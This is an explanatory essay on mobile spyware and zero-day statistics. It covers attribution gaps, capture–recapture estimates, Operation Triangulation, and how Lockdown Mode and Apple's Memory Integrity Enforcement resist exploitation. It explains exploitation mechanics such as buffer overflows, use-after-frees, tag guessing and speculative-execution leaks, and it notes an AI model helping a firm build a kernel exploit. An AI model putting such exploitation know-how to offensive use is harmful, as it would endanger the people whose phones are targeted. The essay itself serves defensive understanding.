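Comparing a count that includes probable cases with a count of firm cases alone can mislead. The full review attributes "at least 10" zero-days to Chinese groups, of which seven are firm cases and three are probable. The right comparison is with all 15 firm and probable state cases. Comparing the 10 with only the 12 firm state cases would make China seem responsible for nearly all of them.

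By either method, spyware companies lead state groups by three attributed flaws. If the 48 unattributed flaws included four more from state groups than from spyware companies, state groups would lead.

Spyware companies had moved ahead of state espionage groups by 2025 because the number of zero-days attributed to states fell further, not because the number attributed to companies rose. For 2023, Stone and colleagues attributed 24 flaws to each group, and both numbers had fallen by 2025. Attribution had also become less complete. Google identified the type of attacker for 60 percent of the flaws it first counted for 2023 but only 47 percent for 2025. Scoop's *Enterprise Security In The Crosshairs* gives the 2024 figure as 34 of 75, or 45 percent.

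A low count for a group is especially hard to interpret. Google attributed five zero-days to North Korean groups in 2024 and none in 2025, but North Korea's hackers are very unlikely to have lost their skills within a year. In 2023 Google could not attribute any Windows zero-days to a spyware company, yet it knew that Candiru had an exploit chain for Windows because it had recovered the chain's first exploit, which attacked Chrome.

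Ranking attackers by these figures would therefore not rank them by skill. A more skilled group can find more flaws, which may raise its count, but it can also be better at avoiding detection, which lowers the count. A group that used 20 zero-days a year without being noticed would have a count of zero.

### Estimating the flaws that nobody caught

Biologists can estimate how many animals live in an area without counting them all. They catch some, tag them and let them go, then catch a second group and see how many have tags. If half of the second group is tagged, the first catch probably included about half of the population. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains this method, known as *capture–recapture*, and notes that people have also used it to estimate the number of faults in software.

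Here is how it would work for zero-days, with invented numbers. Two teams separately look for flaws that attackers exploited on phones in one year. Team A finds 10, team B finds 8, and 4 flaws are on both lists. Team A has therefore found half of team B's flaws. If team A is equally good at finding all the others, its 10 flaws are half of the total, and the total is 20. In general:

estimated total = (team A's finds × team B's finds) ÷ finds in common = (10 × 8) ÷ 4 = 20

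The teams have found 14 different flaws between them, so the estimate implies that six have escaped both.

The formula assumes that the teams work independently, but investigators share leads. Suppose team A tells team B about two flaws that team B had missed. Team B's list grows to 10 and the overlap to 6, so the estimate drops to (10 × 10) ÷ 6, or about 17, even though attackers used just as many flaws as before. Such tips are common. Google's analysts examined a set of malicious images aimed at Samsung phones after a lead from Meta, and Kovacs (2026), in *Apple Patches Zero-Day Linked to 'Extremely Sophisticated Attack'*, reports that Meta also alerted Apple to a zero-day that Apple fixed that September. Sharing helps protect users, but it increases the overlap between the two lists.

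The formula also assumes that every flaw is equally likely to be caught. Suppose attackers used 50 flaws, and 30 of them left no trace that either team could find. The teams still find 10 and 8 of the other 20, with 4 in common, and the estimate is still 20. Nobody could tell from the two lists that the 30 untraceable flaws exist. Flaws that are hard but not impossible to find also make the estimate too low, though by less, because both teams tend to catch the easy ones.

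The estimate can also be too high if one team studied mainly iPhones and the other mainly Android phones, because they would have few finds in common even if they had caught nearly everything. But the estimate will usually be too low when investigators share leads and all miss the best-hidden attacks.

Google counted 41 zero-days in 2022, and Mandiant, a security company that now belongs to Google, separately counted 55. When the two later combined their records, they had 62, so about 34 flaws were on both lists. The formula gives (41 × 55) ÷ 34, or about 66 zero-days, so the two teams together would have missed only about four.

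That is hard to believe. Both counts drew heavily on the same public announcements, so a large overlap was inevitable. Google also knew that several attackers were using zero-click chains, which can contain four flaws each, but its count for 2022 included none of these chains.

Even a good estimate for one year would not show how many flaws attackers have left to find. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, argues that the supply is practically unlimited. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes how a software company could apply capture–recapture to its own code. One team would look for flaws and leave them in place, and the company would then see how many of the same flaws a second team found. But the result may have little value if programmers are changing the code quickly, because their changes add new flaws.

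### What the figures are good for

Google's count is useful as a minimum. If the reports behind it are correct, attackers exploited at least 15 flaws in mobile operating systems before fixes became public in 2025.

The count can also show changes in the kinds of flaws that investigators catch, and some of these changes are hard to explain by better hiding. In 2022 Google said that half of the known exploitable flaws in Chrome were *use-after-frees*, in which a program keeps using memory after giving it up. It then introduced a defense called MiraclePtr. None of the eight Chrome zero-days detected in 2023 was a use-after-free. If half of all exploited flaws had still been of this type, the chance of detecting eight flaws and finding no use-after-frees among them would have been 1 in 256. Attackers who become more secretive presumably hide all types of exploits, so the defense is the better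 explanation.

A count of zero-days does not measure how much attackers exploit flaws overall. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, reports that Google counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August, already more than the 127 in all of 2025. These figures include flaws that attackers began to exploit only after a fix was available, so they can't be compared with the 90 zero-days. Google attributes the increase to attackers turning dangerous flaws into working exploits quickly, "rather than a flood of new zero-days".

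Known zero-days in Apple's products became rarer. *Apple patches CoreGraphics zero-day used in 'extremely sophisticated' targeted attacks* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the one Apple fixed in late September was only its second of the year, while Computer Weekly reports eight in 2025. Meanwhile, criminals and a Russian state group were attacking older iPhones with second-hand exploits. Better phone security may explain the drop, but attackers may also have had less need for zero-days because flaws that Apple had already fixed still worked on so many phones.

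## Why most exposed attacks trace to customers of spyware companies

In Google's counts for 2025, spyware companies have only a small lead over state espionage groups. Their lead is much larger among the phone infections that investigators have described in detail, most of which involve commercial spyware from Candiru or the products Pegasus, Graphite and Predator. This may be because spyware companies' customers carry out most attacks on phones, or because investigators are much better at catching them than at catching top-tier agencies, and there is evidence for both explanations.

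### More customers, more targets and shared tools

Customers of spyware companies probably attack far more people than agencies do with their own exploit chains. Britain estimates that about 100 countries have access to spyware and similar tools. Far fewer can probably build a full chain. One NSO exploit hit more than 1,400 phones in two weeks. Charrier and colleagues write that spyware companies give a wider range of users access to zero-days than ever before.

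Customers of the same spyware company also use the same exploits, and often servers of the same design, so one discovery can expose many customers. According to *A tale of two cybers*, by Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, Citizen Lab had detected spyware servers in 12 countries in 2012 and 51 in 2018. It had documented spyware being used against civil society in only 22 countries, and in the rest it had found servers but no such victims.

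Sharing a product would make customers easier to catch even if they were as careful as agencies. Suppose ten police forces each have a 5 percent chance of making a mistake that exposes their spyware. If each force has its own tool, investigators will expose an average of 0.5 operations. If all ten use the same product and one discovery exposes everyone, investigators have a 40 percent chance of exposing all ten, for an average of four. An equally careful agency with its own tool has only a 5 percent chance of exposure.

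A discovery rarely exposes everyone involved. Citizen Lab could tell that one Graphite customer had targeted two journalists, but it could not identify the customer or its other targets.

### Who examines the phones

The people who take their phones to Citizen Lab or Amnesty International are mostly journalists, activists and opposition politicians, and many customers of spyware companies spy on such people. An agency that wants another country's military plans will instead target the phones of officers and officials.

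Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay measured how much the choice of investigator matters. They collected 700 public reports on targeted hacking from 2009 to 2018, 629 from security companies and 71 from independent research centers. Only 13 percent of the companies' reports mentioned attacks on civil society, and only eight reports tracked the use of commercial spyware. They explain this by the companies' business interests. A public report is partly an advertisement, so companies prefer to write about sophisticated attacks on the kind of organization that can afford their services. (Deibert runs Citizen Lab, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but the counts are striking.)

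The two groups of investigators also blamed different governments. When security companies attributed an attack on civil society to a state, they named China, Russia or Iran in 35 of 40 cases. The independent centers named those three in only 6 of 17 cases, and otherwise named countries such as Ethiopia, Mexico and Saudi Arabia. The study covers all kinds of hacking and ends in 2018, so it can't be used to calculate a correction factor for phone attacks today. It does show that investigators looking at the same kind of victim can name very different attackers.

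The independent labs and the security companies can both miss an agency's attack on an official's phone. The labs never see the phone, and the companies can't monitor an iPhone the way they monitor a computer. American operations are also less likely to be exposed because most of the security companies that publish reports are based in North America and concentrate on America's rivals. Much of the public evidence about American hacking therefore comes from Russian and Chinese organizations with their own political motives.

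### Agencies have other ways in

An agency may not need many phone exploits, since hacked firewalls and routers can give it long-term access to an important network. Charrier and colleagues report that in 2025 Chinese groups using malware called BRICKSTORM broke into technology companies' networks and took intellectual property, possibly including source code, which they could then search for new flaws.

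An agency with access to a mobile operator's systems can also collect call records, ordinary text messages and approximate locations for large numbers of people without hacking their phones. That access doesn't let it read their Signal messages or listen to a conversation in the room, so for some targets it would still need an implant. Network access can also help deliver the implant, as it apparently did in the attack on the Moroccan activist Maati Monjib.

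If agencies mostly use these other routes, the large share of exposed phone attacks traced to spyware companies' customers partly reflects who attacks phones, not only whose attacks are exposed. But an agency that prefers routers may still attack the few phones that matter most to it, and the figures on routers don't show how often that happens.

### Governments and companies that keep quiet

A government that finds a rival's spyware on an official's phone may keep quiet to watch the attackers, hide how it caught them or avoid embarrassment. Russia may have done so for a while in 2023. The Record's *Russia accuses US of hacking thousands of Apple devices* cites Russian media reports that the president's administration told its staff in March to get rid of their iPhones. Russia publicly accused the US in June. Officials may already have known about the attack in March, though they could also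 have acted on a general distrust of American phones.

China is an exception to this silence, but it spoke publicly only years after the alleged attack. In October 2025 its Ministry of State Security accused the US National Security Agency (NSA) of attacking the center that keeps China's standard time. According to Fortune's *China accuses U.S. National Security Agency of using ‘special cyberattack weapons’* (2025), the ministry said the NSA had exploited a foreign phone brand's messaging service in 2022 to steal information from staff members' devices.

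China's computer emergency team published a technical analysis. According to a summary on the blog malagis, the attackers used "Triangulation" on more than ten devices between March 2022 and April 2023. They also got the login for an office computer through a network administrator's phone, then took control of the computer.

The Record's *China claims it caught US attempting cyberattack on national time center* notes that no Chinese ally or private security company has backed the claim, and that the NSA would neither confirm nor deny it. Western commentators see such accusations as attempts to deflect criticism of China's own hacking. Even if the account is accurate, China made it public when the accusation was useful, about two and a half years after the last phone attack it described.

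Companies can also leave out who was behind an attack. In January 2021 Google published an analysis of an operation that had used 11 flaws against iPhones, Android phones and Windows computers. Blechová's *Google shutting down an active counterterrorism operation (2020)* describes how the attackers planted exploits on websites their targets were likely to visit. MIT Technology Review later revealed that the attackers worked for a Western government and were hunting terrorists. According to the magazine's report, quoted in Pixel Envy's *When Google Burned a U.S.-Allied Counterterrorism Operation*, Google's analysts knew who the hackers and their targets were but didn't say.

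*Google's unusual move to shut down an active counterterrorism operation*, by Hasnain, quotes the same report as saying that security companies regularly shut down exploits used by friendly governments but rarely do so publicly. Some attacks by government agencies may therefore already be in the public record, but unattributed. Some of the 48 zero-days from 2025 that Google's review doesn't attribute to anyone could have been used in such attacks.

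### Operation Triangulation

Agencies may also be more careful than customers. Operation Triangulation, which went unnoticed for more than three years, is the best evidence for this on phones. The attack chained four zero-days and required no action from the user. To get around a hardware protection for the phone's memory, one step used a feature of Apple's chips that is not publicly documented. Schneier, in *New iPhone Exploit Uses Four Zero-Days*, calls the attack "nation-state stuff".

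The attackers checked each phone before sending the full implant. They deleted the message that had carried the exploit, and the implant ran only in memory, so a restart removed it. Kaspersky searched backups of the infected phones and found neither the exploit nor the implant, but it did find records of data use by BackupAgent, a program Apple had retired years earlier.

Kaspersky used traffic records from its office Wi-Fi to identify which moments to examine. Its researchers assumed that the attackers could hear them, so they met in person and put their phones in airplane mode. They then spent months waiting for the attackers to infect the phones again and capturing the attack piece by piece, which few victims could have done.

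Russia's security service, the FSB, blamed American intelligence, accused Apple of helping, and said the attack had infected thousands of phones, including some belonging to foreign diplomats in Russia. The FSB published no technical evidence, Apple denied the charge, and the NSA declined to comment. Kaspersky did not name an attacker. Given the quality of the work, a top-tier agency was very probably responsible, but there is no public proof that it was American.

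Kaspersky's chief executive said the attackers had infected several dozen phones belonging to the company's managers. A Kaspersky spokesperson told The Record that the company was probably not the specific target and was "just first to discover it". If so, the other victims either didn't notice the attack or didn't report it.

The FSB's figure, if correct, is also evidence against the idea that agencies go unnoticed mainly because they attack so few people. This operation would have infected thousands of people and stayed secret because each attack was so hard to notice. A chain used against 2,000 people would have an even chance of staying secret only if the risk of exposure were about one in 2,900 per target.

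### State groups that were easier to catch

Some state hackers are less careful. SecurityWeek's *How China Pinned University Cyberattacks on NSA Hackers* describes how Chinese investigators attributed attacks on a Chinese university to the NSA, based on evidence that included human errors, the timing of the attacks and the tools used. If they were right, even one of the world's most capable agencies makes mistakes that reveal its identity. These attacks were on computer networks, but the same people may be no more careful with phones.

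Phone attacks that look like the work of a state have also targeted Tibetans and Uyghurs. In November 2018, senior members of Tibetan groups began receiving suspicious WhatsApp messages and reported them to the Tibetan community's computer emergency team. The Hacker News (2019) reports that Citizen Lab traced the messages to a group it named Poison Carp, whose links led to exploits for iPhones and Android phones. The choice of targets suggests, but doesn't prove, that the group worked for the Chinese state.

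Poison Carp used eight exploits for Android browsers and one iPhone exploit chain, but no zero-days, according to SecurityWeek. The same iPhone exploit and spyware had already turned up in attacks on Uyghurs. The group relied on links that a wary person could forward, and its targets knew where to get help. A spyware company's customer using the same methods would also have been fairly easy to catch.

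The suspected Russian attacks on Ukrainians had similar weaknesses, since they used second-hand kits on public websites that investigators could visit. Customers of spyware companies also used one of those kits, DarkSword, so the distinction between an agency and a customer isn't always clear.

Together these cases suggest that how an attacker works matters more for exposure than whether it is an agency or a spyware company's customer. The public record includes many state groups that send links to activists or put known exploits on websites, but almost no attacks in which an agency uses a private zero-click chain on officials, engineers or other people who never contact a forensic lab. Triangulation is close to such a case, and it came to light through one very unusual group of victims.

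### How much a lopsided sample can hide

A difference in the number of attacks can look much larger than it is if one group is much easier to catch. Suppose, using invented numbers, that customers run 90 operations in a year and investigators expose 30 percent of them, while agencies run 30 and investigators expose 3 percent. Investigators would then expose 27 customer operations and about one agency operation, although customers ran only three times as many.

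- Exposed customer operations: 90 × 0.30 = 27
- Exposed agency operations: 30 × 0.03 = 0.9, or about one

Customers then account for about 27 of the 28 exposed operations, or 96 percent. Someone relying only on the public record would conclude that agencies hardly ever attack phones, although they run a quarter of all the operations.

The same arithmetic shows how little the record can establish by itself. Suppose investigators know only that they exposed 27 customer operations and about one agency operation, and that they catch 30 percent of what customers do. The number of agency operations then depends entirely on how often investigators catch agencies:

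| Share of agency operations exposed | Agency operations in total | Agencies' share of all operations |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 | 3% |
| 3% | 30 | 25% |
| 0.3% | 300 | 77% |

All three rows would produce the same public record on average. Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, because nobody has a reliable figure for the first column.

The number of agency operations exposed each year also varies by chance. If agencies run 30 operations and each has a 3 percent risk of exposure in a given year, the chance that investigators expose none is 40 percent, exactly one 37 percent, and two or more 23 percent. A year with no exposed agency operations would therefore be normal, and so would a year that seemed to show a sudden wave of them.

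In the example, every operation counts equally, however many people it hits. If a typical customer operation hits 100 people and a typical agency operation hits five, the customers' 90 operations reach 9,000 people and the agencies' 30 reach 150. Agencies would then run a quarter of the operations but account for less than 2 percent of the victims. Customers would be a much larger threat to an activist, though someone with secrets that a major power badly wants would have to worry more about the agencies.

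### What would reveal a large hidden share

The claim that a large share of attacks stays hidden can't be tested if every exposed attack is taken as proof that attackers are active and every quiet year as proof that they are skilled. Some claims made by companies that sell phone monitoring have this flaw. But a large hidden share should sometimes become visible in ways that don't depend on catching an attack as it happens.

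Leaked tools are one such way. The Chinese security company Pangu Lab noticed a hack in 2013 but could not map the wider operation until a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked tools belonging to the Equation Group, hackers widely believed to work for the NSA. *Details of an NSA Hacking Operation* (Schneier, 2022) quotes Pangu's finding that the operation had more than 287 targets in 45 countries and lasted over ten years. Pangu does not present it as a phone case, but it shows that an agency can run a large operation for years before outsiders understand it.

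A leak that included an agency's records of phone attacks would be far more informative, because it could fill in the first column of the table. If the records listed 40 operations and the public had known about only one, the exposure rate would be 2.5 percent. If the public had known about 20, it would be 50 percent. Other agencies' rates could still differ, and an agency whose records leak may be less careful than others.

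Old infections can also surface later, once investigators know what to look for. Kaspersky released a tool that checks iPhone backups for traces of Triangulation. If the FSB was right about thousands of infections, people in other countries who search their old backups should be able to find some. China's report about its time center is consistent with this, but independent confirmation from a country that has no dispute with the United States would be much stronger evidence. Antiy, a Chinese security company, has also analyzed old iPhone malware that it attributes to the Equation Group. Such samples suggest that phone attacks by agencies have gone unnoticed before, though there are too few to show how common these attacks were.

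Police or prosecutors who seized a broker's exploit chains could run a third test by comparing them with every attack on record. If investigators had never seen most of the chains, they are probably missing a lot of activity, although some chains may never have been used. The tools that Peter Williams stole could have provided a small version of this test if the authorities had described them. Coruna, which contains code from Triangulation, offers only a hint, because nobody knows how long its exploits were in secret use before Google first saw the kit.

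Some results would be evidence against a large hidden share of attacks. If governments examined thousands of officials' phones for any unexplained behavior, including traces that match no known product, and found almost nothing except Pegasus and its competitors, agencies would probably be using phone exploits rarely. If hundreds of companies that are likely targets monitored their phones' network traffic as closely as Kaspersky did for several years, and none found another operation like Triangulation, it would be much harder to believe that such operations are common.

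## Whether hardened phones stop these attacks

Hardening a phone removes features and blocks techniques that many attacks depend on, so it can stop an exploit that only the attacker knows about. An update can fix only flaws that someone else has found, and investigators can catch only attacks that leave traces. The iPhone's two main protections of this kind are Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that Apple introduced in 2022, and Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE), which is always on in iPhones from the iPhone 17 generation onward.

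### What Lockdown Mode switches off

Lockdown Mode restricts features through which strangers can get data onto a phone. Apple describes the restrictions in its support guide, and the digital rights group EFF lists what users will notice:

| What the mode restricts | Stage of an attack it affects | Attacks that used a similar route |
|---|---|---|
| Message attachments, apart from certain images, videos and audio | Reaching the phone | BLASTPASS, which arrived as a Wallet pass |
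| Animated GIFs in Messages | Reaching the phone | FORCEDENTRY, which arrived as fake GIFs |
| Invitations to services such as Apple's Home app | Reaching the phone | Pegasus attacks through HomeKit |
| FaceTime calls from people the owner hasn't recently called | Reaching the phone | The 2019 Pegasus attack, though that used WhatsApp calls |
| Links and link previews in Messages | Reaching the phone | One-click attacks such as the one on Ahmed Mansoor |
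| Some complex web technologies | Running code | Attacks through web pages and ads |

The last row includes just-in-time compilation of JavaScript, in which a browser translates a page's code into machine code while the page is open so that the code runs faster. This requires the browser to write new code into memory and then run it, which is also what an attacker wants to do. The translator is also complicated enough to contain many flaws. With just-in-time compilation turned off, pages load more slowly and some don't work properly.

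According to Apple's *Harden your devices against mercenary spyware with Lockdown Mode*, the mode adds a protection against physical access by refusing connections to computers and accessories while the phone is locked. It also blocks new configuration profiles, which are files that companies use to manage employees' phones and an attacker could use to change a phone's settings.

Most of these restrictions affect the first stage of an attack chain, and nothing on Apple's lists directly protects the kernel. An attacker who finds a permitted way in, such as a malicious image in an allowed format, faces the iPhone's ordinary defenses but few extra ones. The limits on Messages and FaceTime don't apply to WhatsApp or Signal, which use their own code to process what strangers send.

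Owners can also weaken the mode by exempting apps or websites from its browsing restrictions. Apple advises them to exempt only those they trust, but a watering-hole attack comes from a site the target trusts, so exempting a favorite news site could make the phone vulnerable to such an attack again.

### The record of Lockdown Mode so far

The first evidence that Lockdown Mode works came from an NSO attack through HomeKit and iMessage, which Citizen Lab's *Triple Threat* (2023) named PWNYOURHOME. For a short time, people using Lockdown Mode saw a warning as soon as someone tried the exploit on their phones, whereas Apple's threat notifications often come months later. NSO may then have found a way to avoid triggering the warning, but Citizen Lab had not seen the exploit succeed on any phone in Lockdown Mode. In September 2023, Citizen Lab wrote that it believed Lockdown Mode also blocked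 BLASTPASS, and that Apple's security team had confirmed this.

Google's analysts found that Coruna, the iPhone kit that passed from a spyware company's customer to criminals, checks for Lockdown Mode and stops if it is on. Its exploits may have needed something that the mode disables. But the kit also stops if the visitor is using private browsing, which suggests that its makers wanted to avoid cautious people who might notice an attack. Either way, a phone in Lockdown Mode was safe from this version of the kit. Coruna's check also shows that a website can recognize a phone in Lockdown Mode, so the setting may reveal that the phone's owner has a reason to be careful.

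In Apple's latest public statement on the question, from March 27, 2026, a spokesperson said the company was "not aware of any successful mercenary spyware attacks" on a device in Lockdown Mode (MacTrast, *iPhones in Lockdown Mode Have Never Been Hacked*, 2026). Donncha Ó Cearbhaill, head of Amnesty International's security lab, said that he and his colleagues had seen no evidence of one either. MacTrast's headline goes further than both statements, since neither Apple nor Ó Cearbhaill could know that no attack has ever succeeded.

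How much the statement shows depends partly on how many targets use Lockdown Mode, which Apple hasn't published. Suppose investigators have confirmed 200 infections and the mode gives no protection. If 5 percent of targets had it switched on, about ten of the infected phones should have been in Lockdown Mode, and the chance of finding none would be about one in 29,000, so the clean record would be strong evidence that the mode works. If only 1 percent had it on, about two should have been, and the chance of finding none would be about 13 percent, so the evidence would be weak.

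People who switch on Lockdown Mode probably also install updates sooner and open fewer strange links. Some of their safety may come from those habits.

The statement also covers only what Apple and Amnesty can detect. An attacker who can defeat Lockdown Mode is probably better than average at hiding, so the successful attacks that would disprove the statement are among the hardest to find. Apple spoke only of mercenary spyware, which excludes attacks by a top-tier intelligence agency using its own exploit chain.

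There have been many more possible cases since March. John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab called the scale and geographic spread of public posts about Apple's summer notifications "pretty unprecedented" and suspected that far more people had received one but would never speak publicly, according to Citizen Lab's *‘Unprecedented’ Number of Apple Users Received Recent Spyware Alert* (2026). TechSpot's *Apple is warning iPhone users in 110 countries about mercenary spyware* (2026) describes another set of attacks, which the researcher Costin Raiu first reported on October 30 and considered unrelated to the earlier ones. Apple's statement would carry more weight if the company repeated it after investigating these attacks.

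### How Memory Integrity Enforcement works

Lockdown Mode reduces what can reach a phone, while Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) makes a flaw harder to exploit once an attacker has reached it. MIE targets memory corruption, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. Apple says all known mercenary spyware chains against iPhones have exploited such flaws.

The first layer is the *allocator*, the software that assigns blocks of memory to programs. Attackers often need two different kinds of data to end up in the same place or next to each other, such as bytes from a malicious picture in memory that the phone will read as a list of instructions. Apple's allocators make this harder by keeping different types of data in separate regions. This layer is software, so older iPhones have it too. Apple added it to the kernel in iOS 15 and to apps in iOS 17.

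The allocators can separate data only in pages of 16 kilobytes, and many blocks are much smaller, so the allocators can't protect a small block from a neighbor of the same type. The second layer, *memory tagging*, adds that protection. The allocator gives each small block a secret tag, and the address the program uses to reach the block carries the same tag. The chip compares the two tags every time the program uses the address.

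In a *buffer overflow*, a program writes past the end of its block of memory. Suppose a picture decoder reserves 64 bytes with tag 7, the next block has tag 12, and a flaw makes the decoder write 80 bytes. The first 64 go through because the tags match. The 65th would land in the next block, where the tags don't match, so the chip refuses the write and the system can stop the program.

Tagging also works against use-after-frees. Suppose a messaging app stores a contact in a block with tag 3, deletes the contact and mistakenly keeps the block's address. An attacker then gets the phone to reuse that block for data from a message. Without tagging, the app would treat the attacker's data as a contact. Tagging prevents this because the allocator gives the block a new tag, say 9, when it reuses the memory. The old address still carries tag 3, so the chip stops the app from using it to read the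 block.

The chip designer Arm created the original version of memory tagging, in which each tag has only 16 possible values. Neighboring blocks always get different tags, so a simple overflow into the next block always fails. An attacker who can aim at a more distant block might guess its tag, but a random guess would be right only one time in 16, and two in a row would be right only one time in 256. A wrong guess crashes the program and leaves a log entry, so MIE may also give investigators more evidence of failed attacks.

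An attacker who can find out the tags doesn't need to guess them, so the third layer keeps them secret. Modern chips save time by predicting what a program will do next and starting on it early. When the prediction is wrong, the chip discards the work, but small differences in timing can reveal what it was working on. Apple designed its chips so that the tags don't affect this early work. It also frequently resets the random generator that picks new tags, and it protects the stored tags even from an attacker who has broken into the kernel.

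Apple could not completely remove a kind of leak known as Spectre V1 without slowing the phone too much, so it limited the leak instead. Its engineers estimate that an attacker would typically need 25 or more suitable pieces of code to make an exploit work more than 95 percent of the time.

Arm's design allows a phone to check memory tags after a slight delay. This slows the phone less than checking every access immediately, as Apple does, but it gives an attacker a moment to act before the program stops.

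### Apple's own test and what gets through

Apple's in-house attack team worked on MIE from 2020 to 2025, first on paper, then in simulations and then on prototype chips. The team tried to adapt exploit chains that attackers had used against iPhones, replacing blocked flaws with new ones where it could. It also picked recent flaws that seemed most likely to survive MIE and went through every way of exploiting them. It could not rebuild any of the chains. Apple published a chart of six of them that marks the steps where MIE stops each attack.

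This test is better evidence than a general promise, because Apple's team knew the design and had years to attack it. But Apple chose the exploit chains, ran the test and published the result while launching a new phone. Its team also had less reason than a spyware company to keep going after a failure. The real chains all came from attacks that someone had caught, so the test provides little evidence about the methods of attackers who avoid detection.

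Apple acknowledges that attackers can still exploit some memory flaws, such as an overflow inside a single block. For example, a block might hold a 32-byte user name followed by a setting that records whether the user is an administrator. If a program writes 33 bytes into the name, the last byte overwrites the setting. The chip doesn't detect this because the whole block has one tag. Apple calls such flaws extremely rare and says even fewer are useful for a complete attack.

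MIE also does little against logic errors, where software behaves unsafely without corrupting memory, as in the second half of FORCEDENTRY. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 26.6 and iPadOS 26.6* (2026) includes such an error, in which Game Center mishandled folder paths and could let a malicious app escape its sandbox. An attacker would still need to get code onto the phone first, and that step often involves memory corruption, so MIE could stop a chain even if its later steps used only logic errors.

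### What outsiders have broken since

Some outside evidence supports Apple. Elcomsoft's *New Security Features and Low-Level Extraction of iOS 26* reports that the company's tool for copying data from Apple devices works on older chips but fails on the generation with MIE. Elcomsoft sells this tool to investigators, so it has no commercial reason to exaggerate the difficulty. iVerify's published table of iPhone defenses and the exploits known to have beaten them lists none for MIE.

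That table is undated, though, and researchers have since beaten MIE. The first public case came in May 2026, when the security company Calif announced an exploit that took over the kernel of a Mac with an M5 chip, which has MIE. Calif found the two flaws on April 25 and had a working exploit by May 1, with help from Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. The exploit had to start from an ordinary user account on the same computer, so it covered only one late stage of a spyware chain. Apple has fixed both flaws, according to Calif's *Apple MIE exploitation challenge*.

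In October, at the Hexacon conference in Paris, Calif demonstrated a *jailbreak*, an exploit that removes Apple's restrictions, on an iPhone 18 Pro. WinFuture's *iOS 27-Hack* (2026) reports that the phone ran iOS 27.0.1 and that this was the first jailbreak since iOS 9 to survive a restart on current hardware. iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* describes an iPhone jailbreak, apparently the same one, as bypassing MIE. Calif also showed a one-click attack through Signal and an attack involving iMessage. In *iPhone* (2026), Calif promises to release everything "in due time" but does not say whether the iMessage attack required any action from the owner. If it required none, it would be much stronger evidence that spyware could do the same.

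On November 3 Calif posted a video of a jailbreak on an iPhone 18 Pro in Lockdown Mode. Rechsteiner's *Blockierungsmodus geknackt* (2026) reports that the attack came in a malicious PDF sent through AirDrop, Apple's system for sharing files between nearby devices. AppleInsider's *Apple's Lockdown Mode thwarted by a new persistent iPhone jailbreak* (2026) says that the jailbreak remained after the phone was updated to iOS 27.2.

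The demonstration does not contradict Apple's statement from March, because it was not a spyware attack. The phone's user also accepted the file, so it wasn't a zero-click attack. *Known flaws exploited on older iOS and Android* reports that it is not known whether the attack works if the phone has iOS 27.2 from the start. It also repeats MacTrast's warning that AI makes such videos easy to fake and that the jailbreak may have been in place before filming began.

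The video seems unlikely to be fake, because Apple fixed the flaws behind Calif's Mac exploit and credited two Calif researchers with finding kernel flaws in iOS 26.6. But by November 8 Calif had released no technical details of the Lockdown Mode attack, and Apple had not publicly responded. The video is good evidence that a skilled team can take over the newest iPhone in Lockdown Mode if the owner cooperates, but it doesn't show whether anyone can do so without the owner's help.

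Nobody has publicly confirmed a spyware infection of an iPhone with MIE. These phones have been on sale for little more than a year, and many victims carry older ones. Calif lists one possible threat from September 2026, an iPhone flaw that attackers had exploited and that may have been reachable through WhatsApp without a click. There is no public information on whether the attack worked on phones with MIE.

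Apple is also changing iOS in ways that could help investigators. In September 2026, Calif found Endpoint Security, a system that lets security software monitor activity on Macs, in a test version of iOS 27.2. If Apple opens it to security companies, they would get some of the iPhone access that iVerify has long asked for. More people could then look for infections, which could make the lack of known ones better evidence that hardened phones stop these attacks.

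### Android and WhatsApp

Google offers a similar setting called Advanced Protection on phones with Android 16. When Google introduced it in 2025, the setting turned on memory tagging on phones that support it, restricted the code that speeds up web pages in Chrome, and blocked apps from unknown sources. It also limited USB connections to a locked phone and restarted a phone that had stayed locked for three days. Google also announced an encrypted log of suspicious events, which could help with the poor records that often hinder forensic work on Android.

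Android's setting includes parts of both Apple protections, but the owner has to turn it on, whereas MIE is on by default. Apple argues that Android's memory tagging is also weaker because Google has not integrated it deeply into the operating system. Apple is a competitor, but it can cite published research on two attacks, StickyTags and TikTag. Both revealed the tags on Google's Pixel phones by exploiting speculative execution, in which a chip runs instructions before it knows whether they are needed. This let an attacker bypass tagging in Chrome and in the Linux kernel that Android uses.

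Android's bigger weakness may be the variety of phones that run it. Google controls the Pixel's hardware but not that of most Android phones, many of which don't support memory tagging. Patrick Wardle similarly said in CyberScoop's *Apple’s new Memory Integrity Enforcement system deals a huge blow* that most of Apple's competitors cannot easily copy its approach, which depends on designing the chip and the software together.

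WhatsApp introduced an optional protection, Strict Account Settings, in January 2026. It blocks attachments and media from unknown senders and silences their calls, along with other restrictions. This provides some protection that Lockdown Mode doesn't, since Lockdown Mode doesn't control which files WhatsApp accepts. Blocking media would probably have stopped an ordinary malicious image from a stranger, but it might not have stopped the attacks of August 2025, which used messages that synchronize a user's linked devices. Silencing a call helps against an attack like the one in 2019 only if the app also avoids processing the data that arrives with the call.

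### Updates, restarts and ad blockers

Installing updates promptly is the most useful everyday measure. It stops attacks that use known flaws, including those from second-hand kits such as Coruna, and it can break secret exploits by accident. Apple's iOS 26.6 update of July 2026 fixed dozens of memory flaws, including six in ImageIO, the image library exploited in several zero-click attacks. One of the six could have let a malicious image run code.

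An update does not help against a flaw that nobody has reported. Calif's video also suggests that updating an infected phone may not remove the spyware, even if the update fixes the flaw that let it in. Updating therefore mainly protects phones that are not yet infected.

Restarting a phone removes implants that run only in memory, which is how Pegasus has run on iPhones since about 2021. If infections happened at random times and the owner restarted the phone every night, an implant would last about 12 hours on average. This limits an operator who wants to listen for weeks, but the operator can infect the phone again, and copying files may take much less than 12 hours. The attackers who infected Spanish Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez's phone on May 31, 2021, took 130 megabytes of data the same day.

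Restarting a phone does nothing against spyware that steals data without staying on the device. In the Russian campaign that Sekoia described in November 2026, the attackers took browser cookies from iPhones without installing anything permanent. They could have used those cookies to get into accounts from their own computers. A restart can also destroy evidence, so someone who has received a threat notification should talk to a forensic lab before restarting.

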